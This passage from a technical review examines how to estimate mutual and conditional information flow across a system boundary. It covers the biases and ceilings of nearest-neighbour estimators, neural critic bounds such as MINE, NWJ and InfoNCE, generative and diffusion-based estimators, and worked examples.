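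If no recorded step has a close neighbour in (V, A, P), the shuffle gives the system a future that followed from quite a different present. A better statistic cannot fully correct this. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) derives an upper bound on the power of any valid test when values of Z seldom coincide. It also identifies classes of smooth distributions for which shuffling within bins of Z controls false positives. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) rates nearest-neighbour tests as weak for large conditioning sets and for high dimensions.

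Even a well-calibrated independence test does not establish whether the flow exceeds an investigator's tolerance ε. Rejecting independence is evidence that the flow is above zero, but the flow may still be below ε. Failing to reject may only mean that the recording was too short.

### The ceiling

Strong dependence causes a separate problem that appears even without a condition. Consider one point and its k nearest joint neighbours. The first k − 1 lie strictly within r in both X and Y. The k-th is at distance exactly r in one variable and, ties aside, strictly closer in the other. One of the two counts is therefore at least k − 1 and the other at least k, so each point contributes at least ψ(k) + ψ(k + 1) to the average that the formula subtracts. Hence

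Î(X;Y) ≤ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(k) − ψ(k + 1) = ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1)

which is less than ln N whenever k is at least 1. For the five points above the ceiling is 1.083 nats. With k = 5 and a million samples it is 12.1 nats. The Gaussian test case with 20 pairs and a correlation of 0.9 has a true value of 16.6 nats, and the ceiling does not reach that until N is about 90 million.

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, state the consequence as a theorem about sample size. It concerns the rectangle version of KSG and d scalar variables, with I as their total shared information (for two variables, the ordinary mutual information). For the estimate to lie within an error e of the truth, the number of samples must satisfy

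N ≥ C exp[ (I − e) / (d − 1) ] + 1, where C = exp[ −(k − 1)/k ]

For two variables, each additional nat of true information multiplies the minimum number of samples by 2.72. The proof uses the same argument as the one above. The rectangle version has counts of at least k, which caps the estimate, so the estimate cannot be close to a true value far above the cap. Meeting the minimum is necessary but far from sufficient. In the paper's simulations, the number of samples needed was well above the bound and grew at the same exponential rate. KSG therefore measures strong relationships less well than weak ones, and at a boundary it understates large leaks the most.

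### What goes wrong inside the cube

The ceiling comes from how the estimator counts points, but Gao and colleagues trace the underlying error to the assumption that density is constant within the square reaching to each point's k-th neighbour. When Y nearly equals X, the joint density is a thin ridge along the diagonal, so the square is mostly empty and all its points lie on the ridge. The estimator spreads their probability over the whole square, so it underestimates the density on the ridge and therefore the mutual information. With enough data, the square becomes narrower than the ridge and the assumption holds, but a thinner ridge requires more data.

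Their correction replaces the square by a smaller box that fits the points. Around each point they run a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the k neighbours spread most, and draw a tilted box along those directions. If V is the volume of the original region and V̄ that of the tilted box, the corrected estimate is

Î_corrected = Î − average of ln( V̄ / V )

If the box fills a hundredth of the region at every point, the correction adds 4.6 nats. This term does not depend on N, so it can raise an estimate above the ceiling.

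The correction can also indicate structure where there is none, because a few points from a uniform density will usually fit into a tilted box smaller than the region that contains them. Gao and colleagues therefore apply it only when V̄/V falls below a threshold. They set the threshold by simulation so that uniform data would trigger the correction about once in 200 times. For k = 5 in two dimensions, the threshold is 0.37.

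The corrected estimator assumes that the relationship is locally linear, so that the density is constant within a tilted box. Where that is true, it needs far fewer samples than KSG. On a five-dimensional linear relationship, it reached the true value with 100 samples, while KSG had not converged at 100,000. It converged much more slowly on a five-dimensional quadratic relationship, because a curve is nearly straight only within small neighbourhoods. Gao and colleagues also ranked pairs of World Health Organization indicators by estimated information, hid 90% of the data and ranked them again. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.7 with the correction and 0.4 without it. The corrected ranking was therefore more stable, but this doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because the true values are unknown.

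The correction is hard to apply to a large world because it needs at least as many neighbours as dimensions. With fewer than d neighbours in d dimensions, the tilted box has zero volume and the correction is infinite. With 1,000 variables, each neighbourhood would need at least 1,000 points and would be unlikely to be small enough to be linear. In a sequel, *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015), the same three researchers concede that the threshold was heuristic and came with no guarantee. They instead fit a Gaussian around each point and argue that the bias vanishes in the limit of unlimited data.

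### A bias that more data does not remove

An estimate well below the ceiling might seem safe. Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, show that it need not be. They study a case in which the truth is known exactly. X is a standard Gaussian in p dimensions, and Y is a slightly shrunken copy of X with Gaussian noise added, arranged so that the mean squared difference between them is δ in each coordinate. The mutual information is then I = (p/2) ln(1/δ). They let the number of samples n grow while the noise shrinks, and find that the behaviour of KSG depends on a single quantity, the resolution parameter

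u = n exp(−I) = n δ^(p/2)

The parameter u relates the width of the noise, about √δ, to the distance between neighbouring samples of X, about n^(−1/p). The ratio of the noise width to this distance is u^(1/p), apart from a factor that depends on the local density.

If u tends to zero, which Gorle and Weissman call the thin regime, the noise is too fine for the samples to resolve. A point's neighbours in X are then also its neighbours in Y, almost every count takes its minimum value, and the estimate grows like ln n regardless of the true information. For instance, if the true information is 2 ln n, the KSG estimate is about half that. In the regular regime, the noise shrinks but u grows without limit, so more and more samples fall within the width of the noise and the counts grow in proportion to √u.

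Between the two lies the critical regime, where u settles at a fixed positive value. Apart from the nearest joint neighbours, each marginal count then includes some extra points that are close in X but not in Y, or the reverse. Once the point's position, its noise and the radius are given, the two numbers of extra points follow independent Poisson distributions (the usual law for counts of scattered events) with the same mean μ. This determines the error. Since I = ln n − ln u, subtracting it from the KSG formula removes ln n and leaves the limit

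B(u) = ln u + ψ(k) − E[ ψ(M_x + 1) + ψ(M_y + 1) ]

where M_x and M_y are the limiting counts. Gorle and Weissman prove that the difference between the estimate and the truth converges to B(u) in mean square. The scatter between data sets vanishes, but the bias remains.

Their simulations show that, as with the plug-in estimator, a small spread does not imply a small error. In four dimensions, with k = 5 and u = 1, the standard deviation across data sets fell from 0.080 bits at n = 250 to 0.012 bits at n = 8,000, but the estimates at n = 8,000 were still about 4.38 bits too low.

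The distance from the ceiling doesn't indicate the error either. At n = 8,000, k = 5 and u = 10, the true value is 9.64 bits in every dimension and the ceiling is 10.50 bits. The table gives the mean results over 30 data sets, together with the ratio u^(1/p).

| Dimension p | Noise width relative to sample spacing | Mean bias in bits | Saturated neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −0.41 | 4.7% |
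| 2 | 3.2 | −1.05 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 1.8 | −2.40 | 0.03% |

The same u corresponds to a much coarser resolution in four dimensions than in one, which fits the growth of the bias.

Gorle and Weissman propose the diagnostic in the last column. A neighbourhood is saturated when its two counts are k − 1 and k, the smallest possible pair, so it raises the estimate as much as any neighbourhood can. In the five-point example, A, B and D are saturated. As u rises from zero, the expected share of saturated neighbourhoods falls steadily from one to zero. An investigator can therefore infer u from the observed share, look up B(u) and subtract it from the estimate. At n = 8,000 and u of about 0.75, this correction reduced the typical error from 3.00 to 0.04 bits in one dimension, and from 4.67 to 0.85 bits in four.

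The four-dimensional result is worse because saturation is rare there. The observed share of saturated neighbourhoods was about half of what the theory predicts, so the procedure overestimated u and corrected too little. With the true u, the error would have been 0.014 bits. A low share is also poor evidence that the estimate is accurate. A neighbourhood is saturated only if both counts of extra points are zero, which has probability exp(−2μ). If each count averages 4, this happens in 0.03% of neighbourhoods. The bias, however, depends on the whole distribution of the counts. In the last row of the table, almost no neighbourhoods are saturated, yet KSG underestimates the information by a quarter.

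These results cover a Gaussian channel with a fixed number of dimensions and no conditioning. If the system is known to be Gaussian, it is better to estimate the variance of X − Y directly, which beat the corrected KSG overall in the simulations. For infiltration, the law is mainly a reason for caution about the difference formula, because each of its two estimates may be more than two bits too low and the two biases need not be equal.

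KSG estimates cannot be treated as a lower bound on the flow, even though the errors described so far mostly make them too low. Gorle and Weissman calculate that in four dimensions with k = 5, the limiting bias is −0.113 bits at u = 10⁴, +0.037 bits at u = 10⁶ and +0.004 bits at u = 10¹². They also prove that wherever the limiting bias is positive, the probability that the estimate exceeds the true value tends to one as the number of samples grows.

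## Neural estimators that aim at a lower bound

A nearest-neighbour estimate can be too low or too high, so it cannot establish on its own that a boundary leaks. Establishing a leak requires a guaranteed lower bound. Since about 2018, machine-learning researchers have tried to obtain lower bounds by training a neural network, called a critic, to score how well two values match. If the critic can distinguish genuine pairs from mismatched ones, the two variables must share information, and its scores give a lower bound on how much.

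### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

Let P be the joint distribution of X and Y, and let Q be the distribution they would have if they were independent, with density p(x)p(y). The mutual information is D(P‖Q), which is the average under P of ln r, where

r(x,y) = p(x,y) / ( p(x)p(y) )

is the density ratio. It measures how much more often a pair occurs than it would by chance.

Now let T be any function that gives each pair a score. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, prove the bound by using T to reweight Q into a new distribution G:

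g(x,y) = p(x)p(y) e^T(x,y) / Z, where Z = E_Q[e^T]

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The logarithm of g(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)) is T − ln Z, so

I(X;Y) − ( E_P[T] − ln Z ) = E_P[ ln( p(x,y) / g(x,y) ) ] = D(P‖G) ≥ 0

and therefore

I(X;Y) ≥ E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T]

This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound. Each critic corresponds to a guess G at the joint distribution, and the bound falls short of the true mutual information by the divergence of P from G. The best critic is ln r plus any constant, because the constant adds the same amount to both terms and cancels.

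In the coin example, where the viscera copy a fair coin a tenth of the time, r is 1.1 for pairs that agree and 0.9 for pairs that disagree. The best critic scores them ln 1.1 and ln 0.9, and the bound is 0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9 − ln 1, or 0.005 nats, which is the true flow. A cruder critic that scores agreement 1 and disagreement 0 gives −0.07 nats, a valid but useless lower bound.

### Three ways to train a critic

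Belghazi and colleagues' estimator, MINE, trains a neural network T to make the Donsker–Varadhan expression as large as possible. Each training step averages T over a batch of recorded pairs. It then shuffles the Y-values among the pairs, which breaks any link between X and Y, and averages e^T over the shuffled pairs. Taking the logarithm of a small batch's average biases the training signal, and Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by keeping a running average across batches.

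The 2018 paper that introduced MINE tested it against KSG on Gaussian variables. Both matched the true value with one variable on each side, and MINE did much better with twenty. *NMINE* (2026), which trains on the same expression as MINE to estimate a normalised version of mutual information, reports better accuracy than a KSG-based method on Gaussians of one to eight dimensions.

A second bound, called NWJ, comes from Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*. They derived it from convex duality, but it also follows from the Donsker–Varadhan bound, because ln z is at most z/e for every positive z:

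I(X;Y) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[e^(T − 1)]

NWJ uses the same samples as MINE, and training again raises the right-hand side. For any critic, the NWJ bound is never higher than the Donsker–Varadhan bound, but it has no logarithm outside an average, so a sample average estimates it without bias. The best critic is 1 + ln r, with no free constant, so the network has to learn the scale of the ratio as well as its shape.

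Nguyen and colleagues also prove that their estimate can approach the true divergence at the rate 1/√n for n samples. This requires the density ratio to belong to a class of functions whose smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives they have, exceeds half the number of variables. With 1,000 variables, the functions would need more than 500 derivatives.

The third bound is InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. It works like a multiple-choice test. From a batch of K recorded pairs, the critic takes each y in turn and tries to pick out its partner from the K values of x. The objective is

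I_NCE = average over i of ln [ e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xⱼ,yᵢ) ) ]

The other pairs in the batch supply the mismatches. Training raises the true partner's share of the total score. The best critic is ln r plus any function of y alone, since adding such a function multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The original derivation relied on an approximation, but Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, proved without it that the expected value of I_NCE never exceeds the mutual information for any critic.

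### The ceiling on InfoNCE

The true partner's term e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) is also one of the K positive terms in the denominator's sum. The sum is therefore larger than that term, so the fraction is less than K and I_NCE is always below ln K. If a system's viscera copy 60 independent fair coins, the flow is 41.6 nats, and the InfoNCE estimate cannot reach that value with fewer than 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) candidates.

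The shortfall begins well before the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that even the best critic cannot take the expected value of InfoNCE above

I − ln( 1 + (e^I − 1)/K )

where I is the true value. This gives the following limits in nats.

| Candidates K | True value 1 | True value 5 | True value 10 | True value 16.6 |
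|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.97 | 3.81 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 4.87 | 6.89 | 6.93 |
| 65,536 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 9.71 | 11.09 |

Larger batches require much more computation, because a critic that takes x and y together must score K² pairs, or 4.3 billion for the last row. The limit hardly matters when dependence is weak. With 64 candidates, it lowers the estimate of a 0.005-nat flow by less than 2%. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), which applies InfoNCE to physics, notes that the ceiling is not a concern there because the information is at most a few bits.

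Averaging the trained critic's ln r over genuine pairs is not a reliable way around the ceiling, because InfoNCE fixes the critic only up to an unknown function of y, so the average could take any value. Ryu and colleagues remove this freedom by adding trials in which none of the K candidates is the true partner, and an extra answer, the "anchor", for those trials. The critic must then learn r itself to detect whether any candidate is genuine. The average of ln r was the most accurate estimate in their tests, and ln K does not limit it. However, it is not a lower bound, because a critic that overestimates every ratio will raise it.

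### A bound on average is not a bound on the sample

The three inequalities hold for expectations under P and Q. An investigator has only averages over a finite sample, and an estimate computed from them can exceed the true mutual information.

The most serious cause is overfitting. Suppose a recording contains N pairs, all different. A flexible enough network can learn to give every recorded pair a score of M and every other pair a score of 0. If no shuffled pair matches a recorded one, MINE's estimate is M − ln 1 = M, and further training can raise M without limit, even for independent variables. Averaging e^T over all N² combinations, which include the recorded pairs, bounds the estimate, but it then approaches ln N, the same uninformative value that counting gives when no state recurs.

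*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) describes this "runaway growth" and proposes a rule for stopping training early. With that rule and a regularised critic, it reports reliable estimates up to about 10 bits, or 7 nats. This holds when the dependence lies in a few hidden dimensions, the critic can represent it, and the data set is large enough. According to the paper, estimation without this low-dimensional structure may be infeasible at any accessible sample size.

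A more general remedy is to train the critic on one part of the data and evaluate it on another, as *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (2019) does. Because the held-out data cannot have influenced the critic, the expected values of NWJ and InfoNCE on those data are true lower bounds. MINE's expected value still need not be a lower bound. The logarithm of a sample average is, on average, below the logarithm of the true average, so MINE tends to subtract too little. Poole and colleagues conclude that its estimates are "neither an upper or lower bound on MI".

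A guarantee must also account for sampling error. Suppose an investigator limits the critic's scores to between −2 and 2, trains it on separate data, and computes InfoNCE on 1,000 independent held-out batches of 64 pairs. Each batch gives a value between −4 and 4. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expectation, implies that the average over the batches exceeds its expectation by 0.39 nats or more with probability below 1%. An average of 1 nat therefore guarantees at least 0.61 nats of mutual information with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution. This guarantee would not hold for 64,000 successive steps of a single recording, because they are not independent.

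### Averages that depend on pairs nobody observes

NWJ and MINE have no built-in ceiling like that of InfoNCE, but they fail in another way when the flow is large. In the earlier example, where the viscera copy 60 fair coins, the ratio r is 2⁶⁰ when the two sets of coins match and zero when they don't. Shuffled pairs match with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, so the true average of r over them is one. But no feasible sample of shuffled pairs will contain a match, so the sample average is zero. With the best possible critic, the NWJ estimate is therefore 42.6 nats, one nat too high.

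MINE can have much larger errors. If a critic scores matches 1,000 and everything else 0, and the shuffled pairs contain no matches, the estimate is 1,000 nats, although the true value of the Donsker–Varadhan expression for that critic is 41.6. Held-out data do not help, because the shuffled held-out pairs contain no matches either.

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, turn this into a general argument about the Donsker–Varadhan bound. Let the scores run from 0 to F. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of being absent from N shuffled samples. If such an event scores F, it adds e^F/N to the true average of e^T. A cautious estimator must assume that it missed an event of this kind, and so must subtract at least F − ln N. The first term of the bound is at most F, which leaves no more than ln N. (McAllester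 and Stratos go on to prove a similar limit for every distribution-free lower bound, however one computes it.)

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, express the same difficulty as a variance. Since r has an average of one under Q, its variance there is

Var_Q[r] = E_Q[r²] − 1 = E_P[r] − 1 ≥ e^(E_P[ln r]) − 1 = e^I − 1

The second equality holds because weighting Q by r gives P. The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Averaging over n independent shuffled pairs divides the variance by n, so NWJ with its best critic has a variance of at least (e^I − 1)/n. The same expression applies to MINE when n is large. A different critic may have less variance, but it gives a looser bound.

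This is only a minimum. For the Gaussian test case with d pairs of variables, each with correlation ρ, E_P[r] is (1 − ρ²)^(−d), which equals e^(2I). Bringing the standard deviation of the average of r down to 1 takes about 22,000 shuffled pairs if the true mutual information is 5 nats, and 2.7 × 10¹⁴ if it is 16.6 nats.

Poole and colleagues measured the resulting trade-off in 2019 on 20-dimensional Gaussians, using the best critic for each bound. NWJ estimates were right on average but varied widely when the information was large and the batch small. InfoNCE estimates varied little, but they saturated at ln K, the logarithm of the batch size, so their error grew with the true value. The team also built a family of bounds between the two, in which a parameter α raises the ceiling from ln K to ln(K/α) but also increases the variance. With K = 64 and α = 0.01, the ceiling rises from 4.2 to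 8.8 nats. None of their bounds combined low bias with low variance when the information was large and the batch small. Their experiments with trained critics also used an unlimited supply of fresh data, which rules out overfitting, whereas someone with a single recording of a living system would face overfitting as well as the trade-off between bias and variance.

Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, reduces the variance by clipping e^T to between e^(−τ) and e^τ before averaging it. On their 2019 benchmark, its variance was up to nearly a hundred times lower than NWJ's, with similar bias. But the clipped estimate is no longer a lower bound, so it can't guarantee that a reported breach is real. With the 60 coins, τ = 5 and a perfect critic, almost every shuffled pair contributes e^(−5) instead of zero, and the estimate is 46.6 nats even with unlimited data.

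### The sample size claimed for MINE

Belghazi and colleagues published a theorem that seemed to promise much better. Suppose that the critic has d adjustable weights and that its scores lie between −M and M. According to the theorem, apart from slowly varying factors, a sample proportional to

M² d (M + ln d) / ε²

is enough to bring the estimate within ε of the best value that the network could achieve with unlimited data. This is a polynomial in every quantity, with no exponential growth. *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* used the theorem to calculate that a network with 10,000 weights and M = 1 would need 18,756,256 samples for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

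McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in the proof. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the averages of both T and e^T. The inequality depends on the range of the quantity being averaged, and the proof uses a range based on M in both cases. But e^T can be as large as e^M, so the correct sample size grows exponentially with M.

When scores lie between −M and M, the Donsker–Varadhan expression is at most 2M, so the network's estimate in the calculation above could not have exceeded 2 nats. An estimate of I nats requires M to be at least I/2. Hoeffding's sample size grows with the square of the range of the exponentiated scores, so it grows at least as fast as e^(2M), which is at least e^I. This agrees with the variance found by Song and Ermon.

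The mistake does not affect a separate theorem by Belghazi and colleagues that MINE converges to the true value as the sample size goes to infinity, if the network is large enough. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) cites later finite-sample error bounds for networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. The bounds reflect a trade-off, since a richer network can approximate the best critic more closely but needs more data to train.

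### Conditioning on the boundary

Everything so far concerns ordinary mutual information. Infiltration is the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z, where X is again (V′, A′), Y is E and Z is (V, A, P). There are two main ways to adapt a critic to this condition.

The simpler method is to train two critics, one for each term of the difference formula. Some researchers use more terms. *HiMaCon* (2025), which learns concepts for robot manipulation from unlabelled data, adds two MINE estimates and subtracts two others. With any number of terms, subtracting estimates means the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

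With InfoNCE, the difference can also vanish. Suppose the present viscera and boundary already hold copies of 30 fair coins in the environment, and at the next step the viscera copy 10 more. The system shares 27.7 nats with E with the next step included and 20.8 without it, so the infiltration is 6.9 nats. With 1,000 candidates and the best critics, InfoNCE gives about 6.9 nats for each term, and the difference is less than a millionth of a nat. The estimate misses the infiltration because the system already shared so much information with E.

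Song and Ermon observed a similar failure on images. They estimated the information between an image and its top rows, then repeated the estimate for a pair of independent images, which should double the result. With the critic-based estimators, the ratio of the second estimate to the first fell towards one as the number of rows increased. An estimator that misses the information added by a second image would probably also miss a leak added to an existing dependence.

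The other approach treats conditional mutual information as a single divergence, that of p(x,y,z) from p(x,z)p(y|z). One critic can bound it, given samples from the second distribution. Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan explain in *CCMI* (2019) why shuffling can't produce these samples. It would break the link between E and (V′, A′), as intended, but also the link between E and (V, A, P), which has to stay. The critic would then count everything the system already shares with its surroundings as infiltration.

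The critic needs a fresh environment drawn from the distribution of environments compatible with the present viscera and boundary. A recording of a large system usually contains only one environment for each such state. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) acknowledges that investigators usually don't know this kind of distribution and can't sample from it, and its experiments on simulated data assume a Gaussian instead. Mukherjee and colleagues tried two kinds of generative network and a local shuffle like Runge's, which needs recorded steps with similar Z.

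A generator that produces the wrong distribution g(y|z) causes an error of known form. Mukherjee and colleagues show that the critic's target becomes

I(X;Y|Z) + D( p(y,z) ‖ p(z)g(y|z) )

The second term is never negative, so an imperfect generator makes a sealed boundary appear to leak. For one Gaussian variable in the environment, a generator whose mean is wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.005 nats, as much as the leak in the coin example. With 100 such variables, independent of one another given Z, it adds 0.5 nats. Estimating the second term and subtracting it is possible, but makes the answer a difference again. An experimenter who sets the environment at random knows the distribution and avoids the problem.

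In their 2019 experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to tell the two kinds of sample apart and converted its probability γ that a sample is genuine into a ratio, γ/(1 − γ). They obtained good estimates with up to 100 dimensions, whereas KSG gave no reasonable estimates beyond five. The difference formula did best among their methods, even though it doesn't guarantee a lower bound. They also prove that their estimate of ordinary mutual information exceeds the true value by a large margin with probability at most 2e^(−Cn). The proof depends on several assumptions, and the constant C is unspecified, so an investigator can't use the result to decide how long to record.

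*TENDE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2025), a more recent conditional estimator, uses diffusion models instead of a critic to estimate transfer entropy, which has the same form as infiltration. This method adds noise to the data in small steps and trains a network to approximate the score, which is the gradient of the noisy data's log density. The divergence between two distributions equals a weighted average of the squared difference between their scores, summed over all noise levels, plus a remainder that becomes negligible when the final noise is strong enough.

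For infiltration, the two distributions are p(V′,A′ | V,A,P,E) and p(V′,A′ | V,A,P). A network can learn both scores from the recorded steps alone. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues report better accuracy than nearest-neighbour estimators and earlier neural ones on synthetic benchmarks. They recommend this direct form over subtracting one estimate from another, partly because it can never be negative. But it isn't a lower bound, because errors in the learned scores can push the estimate above or below the true value. At a sealed boundary the two true scores are identical, so any difference between the learned ones counts as infiltration.

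## Estimators built on generative models

Assigning probabilities to data, as a generative model does, is harder than distinguishing genuine pairs from mismatched ones, as a critic does. But it lets us measure the information Y carries about X by how much better X can be predicted with Y than without it.

### The difference of two log losses

McAllester and Stratos start from the identity I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) and estimate each entropy with a fitted model. Let q(x) be a model of X alone and q(x|y) a model of X given Y. The log loss of a model is the average of −ln q over the data, so it is large when the model gave low probability to what happened. Its expected value is

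E[ −ln q(x) ] = H(X) + D( p(x) ‖ q(x) )

The divergence is never negative, so the loss bounds the entropy from above, and a better model brings it closer. The same holds for the model of X given Y. Subtracting one loss from the other gives

I(X;Y) + D( p(x) ‖ q(x) ) − D( p(x|y) ‖ q(x|y) )

where the last divergence is an average over y. The errors of the two models push the result in opposite directions, so the difference of two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound. McAllester and Stratos call this estimator the difference of entropies.

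For infiltration, the model without Y is a decision rule in Critch's sense, which predicts (V′, A′) from V, A and P. The other model also receives the environment, E. The estimate is how much adding E improves the prediction, so it will tend to be too high if the decision rule is poor and too low if the other model captures the environment's influence poorly.

In the earlier example, the viscera copy a fair coin a tenth of the time. The best decision rule has a loss of 0.6931 nats and the best predictor that sees the coin has a loss of 0.6881 nats. The difference, 0.005 nats, is the true flow. If the decision rule wrongly gives heads a probability of 0.6, its loss is 0.7136 nats and the estimate rises to 0.025 nats, five times the true flow. If instead the predictor that sees the coin expects V′ and E to agree 65% of the time rather than 55%, its loss is 0.7094 nats and the estimate falls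 to −0.016 nats.

Sampling error is the smaller problem. Suppose that (V′, A′) consists of 1,000 binary cells and that the investigator mixes a uniform distribution into the model with a weight of 1%. The loss on any outcome is then at most 698 nats. With the confidence interval that McAllester and Stratos use, 100,000 independent held-out steps are enough to estimate the expected loss to within 3.6 nats with 99% confidence, even if the entropy is hundreds of nats.

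What the data cannot reveal is how far the loss lies above the entropy. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator looks like fair coin tosses to any model that lacks the seed, although the seed determines every digit. McAllester and Stratos remark that a lower bound on entropy would amount to a proof that no superintelligent model could predict the data much better. (Someone who knows the transition rule can use its exact noise in place of the second model.)

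### The 128-dimensional comparison

In 2020 McAllester and Stratos compared their estimator with critic-based ones on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussians. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 fresh pairs. The results, in nats, were as follows.

| True value | Difference of entropies, Gaussian models | Difference of entropies, logistic models | MINE | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
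| 4.13 | 4.19 | 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 |
| 18.41 | 18.38 | 18.42 | 9.38 | 4.82 |
| 106.29 | 104.18 | 104.16 | 34.56 | 4.85 |

InfoNCE stopped at ln 128, which is 4.85. The difference of entropies came within 2% of a value more than twenty times larger.

The comparison favoured it in two ways. McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator's settings against the true answer, which an investigator would not have. More importantly, the Gaussian models were fitted to Gaussian data. The logistic models did equally well despite having the wrong shape, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because X and X given Y are both Gaussian here and differ only in location and width. The best logistic fit to a Gaussian has the same excess loss whatever the Gaussian's width, so the two errors cancel in the subtraction.

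When the shape is badly wrong, the errors may not cancel. *MINDE* (Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi, 2023) included the estimator with Gaussian models in a larger comparison. On one heavy-tailed distribution with a true mutual information of 0.2 nats, it gave an estimate of 6.7 nats.

McAllester and Stratos also applied their estimator to text, with neural language models in place of Gaussians. Pairs of related news articles shared an estimated 120 bits, and English–German translation pairs shared 55. For shuffled articles, where the true value should be about zero, the estimate was −2.4 bits, so the models' errors nearly cancelled. No one knows the true value for the related articles. The articles averaged 296 words, so 120 bits is about 0.4 bits per word. If a better language model lowered the loss on articles predicted without their related article by 0.1 bits per word, and the loss with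 the related article stayed the same, the estimate would fall by about 30 bits.

### Normalising flows

A more flexible family of models is less likely to assume the wrong shape for the data's distribution. A normalising flow is an invertible neural network that maps complicated data to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. It gives an explicit density for the original data because one can compute how much the network stretches or compresses space at each point. *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (2025) uses flows to fit the two densities whose entropies are subtracted, both at the same time.

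Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows*, use flows in another way. Since relabelling the values of either variable leaves mutual information unchanged, they pass X through one flow and Y through another, and train both so that the transformed pair looks jointly Gaussian. The familiar formula then applies:

Î = −½ Σ ln(1 − ρⱼ²)

where ρⱼ is the correlation of the j-th transformed pair. No subtraction of large entropies remains. Butakov and colleagues prove that the error is at most D(p‖q), the divergence of the transformed pair's true distribution from the fitted Gaussian. An investigator cannot compute this bound, however, because it depends on the unknown p.

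They also give an example in which the formula fails completely. Let X be a standard Gaussian and let Y equal X or −X, depending on a fair coin toss. Both variables are already Gaussian and their correlation is zero, so the formula gives zero. But Y determines X exactly except for its sign, so the true mutual information is infinite. Butakov and colleagues prove that the Gaussian version of their estimator converges to the true value only when the pair can be made jointly Gaussian by applying a separate invertible map to each variable. Nothing suggests that a cell and its surroundings would meet this condition.

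### How diffusion measures information

Diffusion estimators do not require a choice of family. Franzese and colleagues built MINDE, the first of the series to which the transfer-entropy estimator TENDE belongs. Let

X_t = X + √t Z

where Z is standard Gaussian noise, so that t is the variance of the added noise. (MINDE also shrinks X as it adds noise, which does not affect the principle.) Let s(x_t) be the score of X_t, again the gradient of its log density, and s(x_t|y) the score given Y = y.

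A network learns these scores by predicting the noise in a noisy value x_t. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is −√t times the score, so a network that predicts the noise well has learned the score. In MINDE-C, one network learns both scores by receiving y in some training examples and a blank in others.

The step from scores to information rests on a fact about noise. If one adds the same noise to two distributions p and q, they become harder to tell apart and their divergence falls. As t increases, it falls at the rate

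½ E ‖ s_p(x_t) − s_q(x_t) ‖²

where the average is over noisy samples from p. With enough noise, the divergence all but vanishes. Adding up everything it lost on the way therefore recovers its original value. Taking p to be the distribution of X given Y and q to be that of X alone, and averaging over Y, gives

I(X;Y) = ½ ∫ E ‖ s(x_t|y) − s(x_t) ‖² dt, with t running from zero to infinity

The Gaussian test case confirms it. For one pair with correlation ρ, X_t has variance 1 + t, and 1 − ρ² + t once Y is known. The average squared difference of the scores works out to

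1/(1 − ρ² + t) − 1/(1 + t)

and half its integral is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), the exact value.

*MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula that is easier to picture. Two denoisers recover X from a noisy copy, and only one of them is given Y. Mutual information is half the difference between their errors, integrated over all signal-to-noise ratios. If Y doesn't reduce the error at any signal-to-noise ratio, X and Y are independent.

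These MINDE formulas average squared differences over recorded pairs with noise added, and each independent pair of coordinates adds its own share to the total. They have no ceiling at ln N or ln K because MINDE doesn't average an exponential over shuffled pairs or pick from K candidates.

The ln N limit of McAllester and Stratos applies to guaranteed lower bounds, and MINDE avoids it by not being one. If the learned scores contain errors e_p and e_q, the estimate is off by

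½ ∫ E [ ‖e_p − e_q‖² + 2 (s_p − s_q)·(e_p − e_q) ] dt

The first term is never negative, but the second can be positive or negative. Only the difference between the two errors matters, so any mistake the network makes both with and without Y cancels out.

In the 2023 tests on 40 distributions, with 100,000 training samples, MINDE-C came within about 0.1 nats of the true value on 35 distributions, and MINE, the second best, on 24. None of the true values exceeded 1.7 nats. MINDE also passed the test that adds a second, independent pair of images, which Song and Ermon's critic networks had failed, though Franzese and colleagues compressed the images first.

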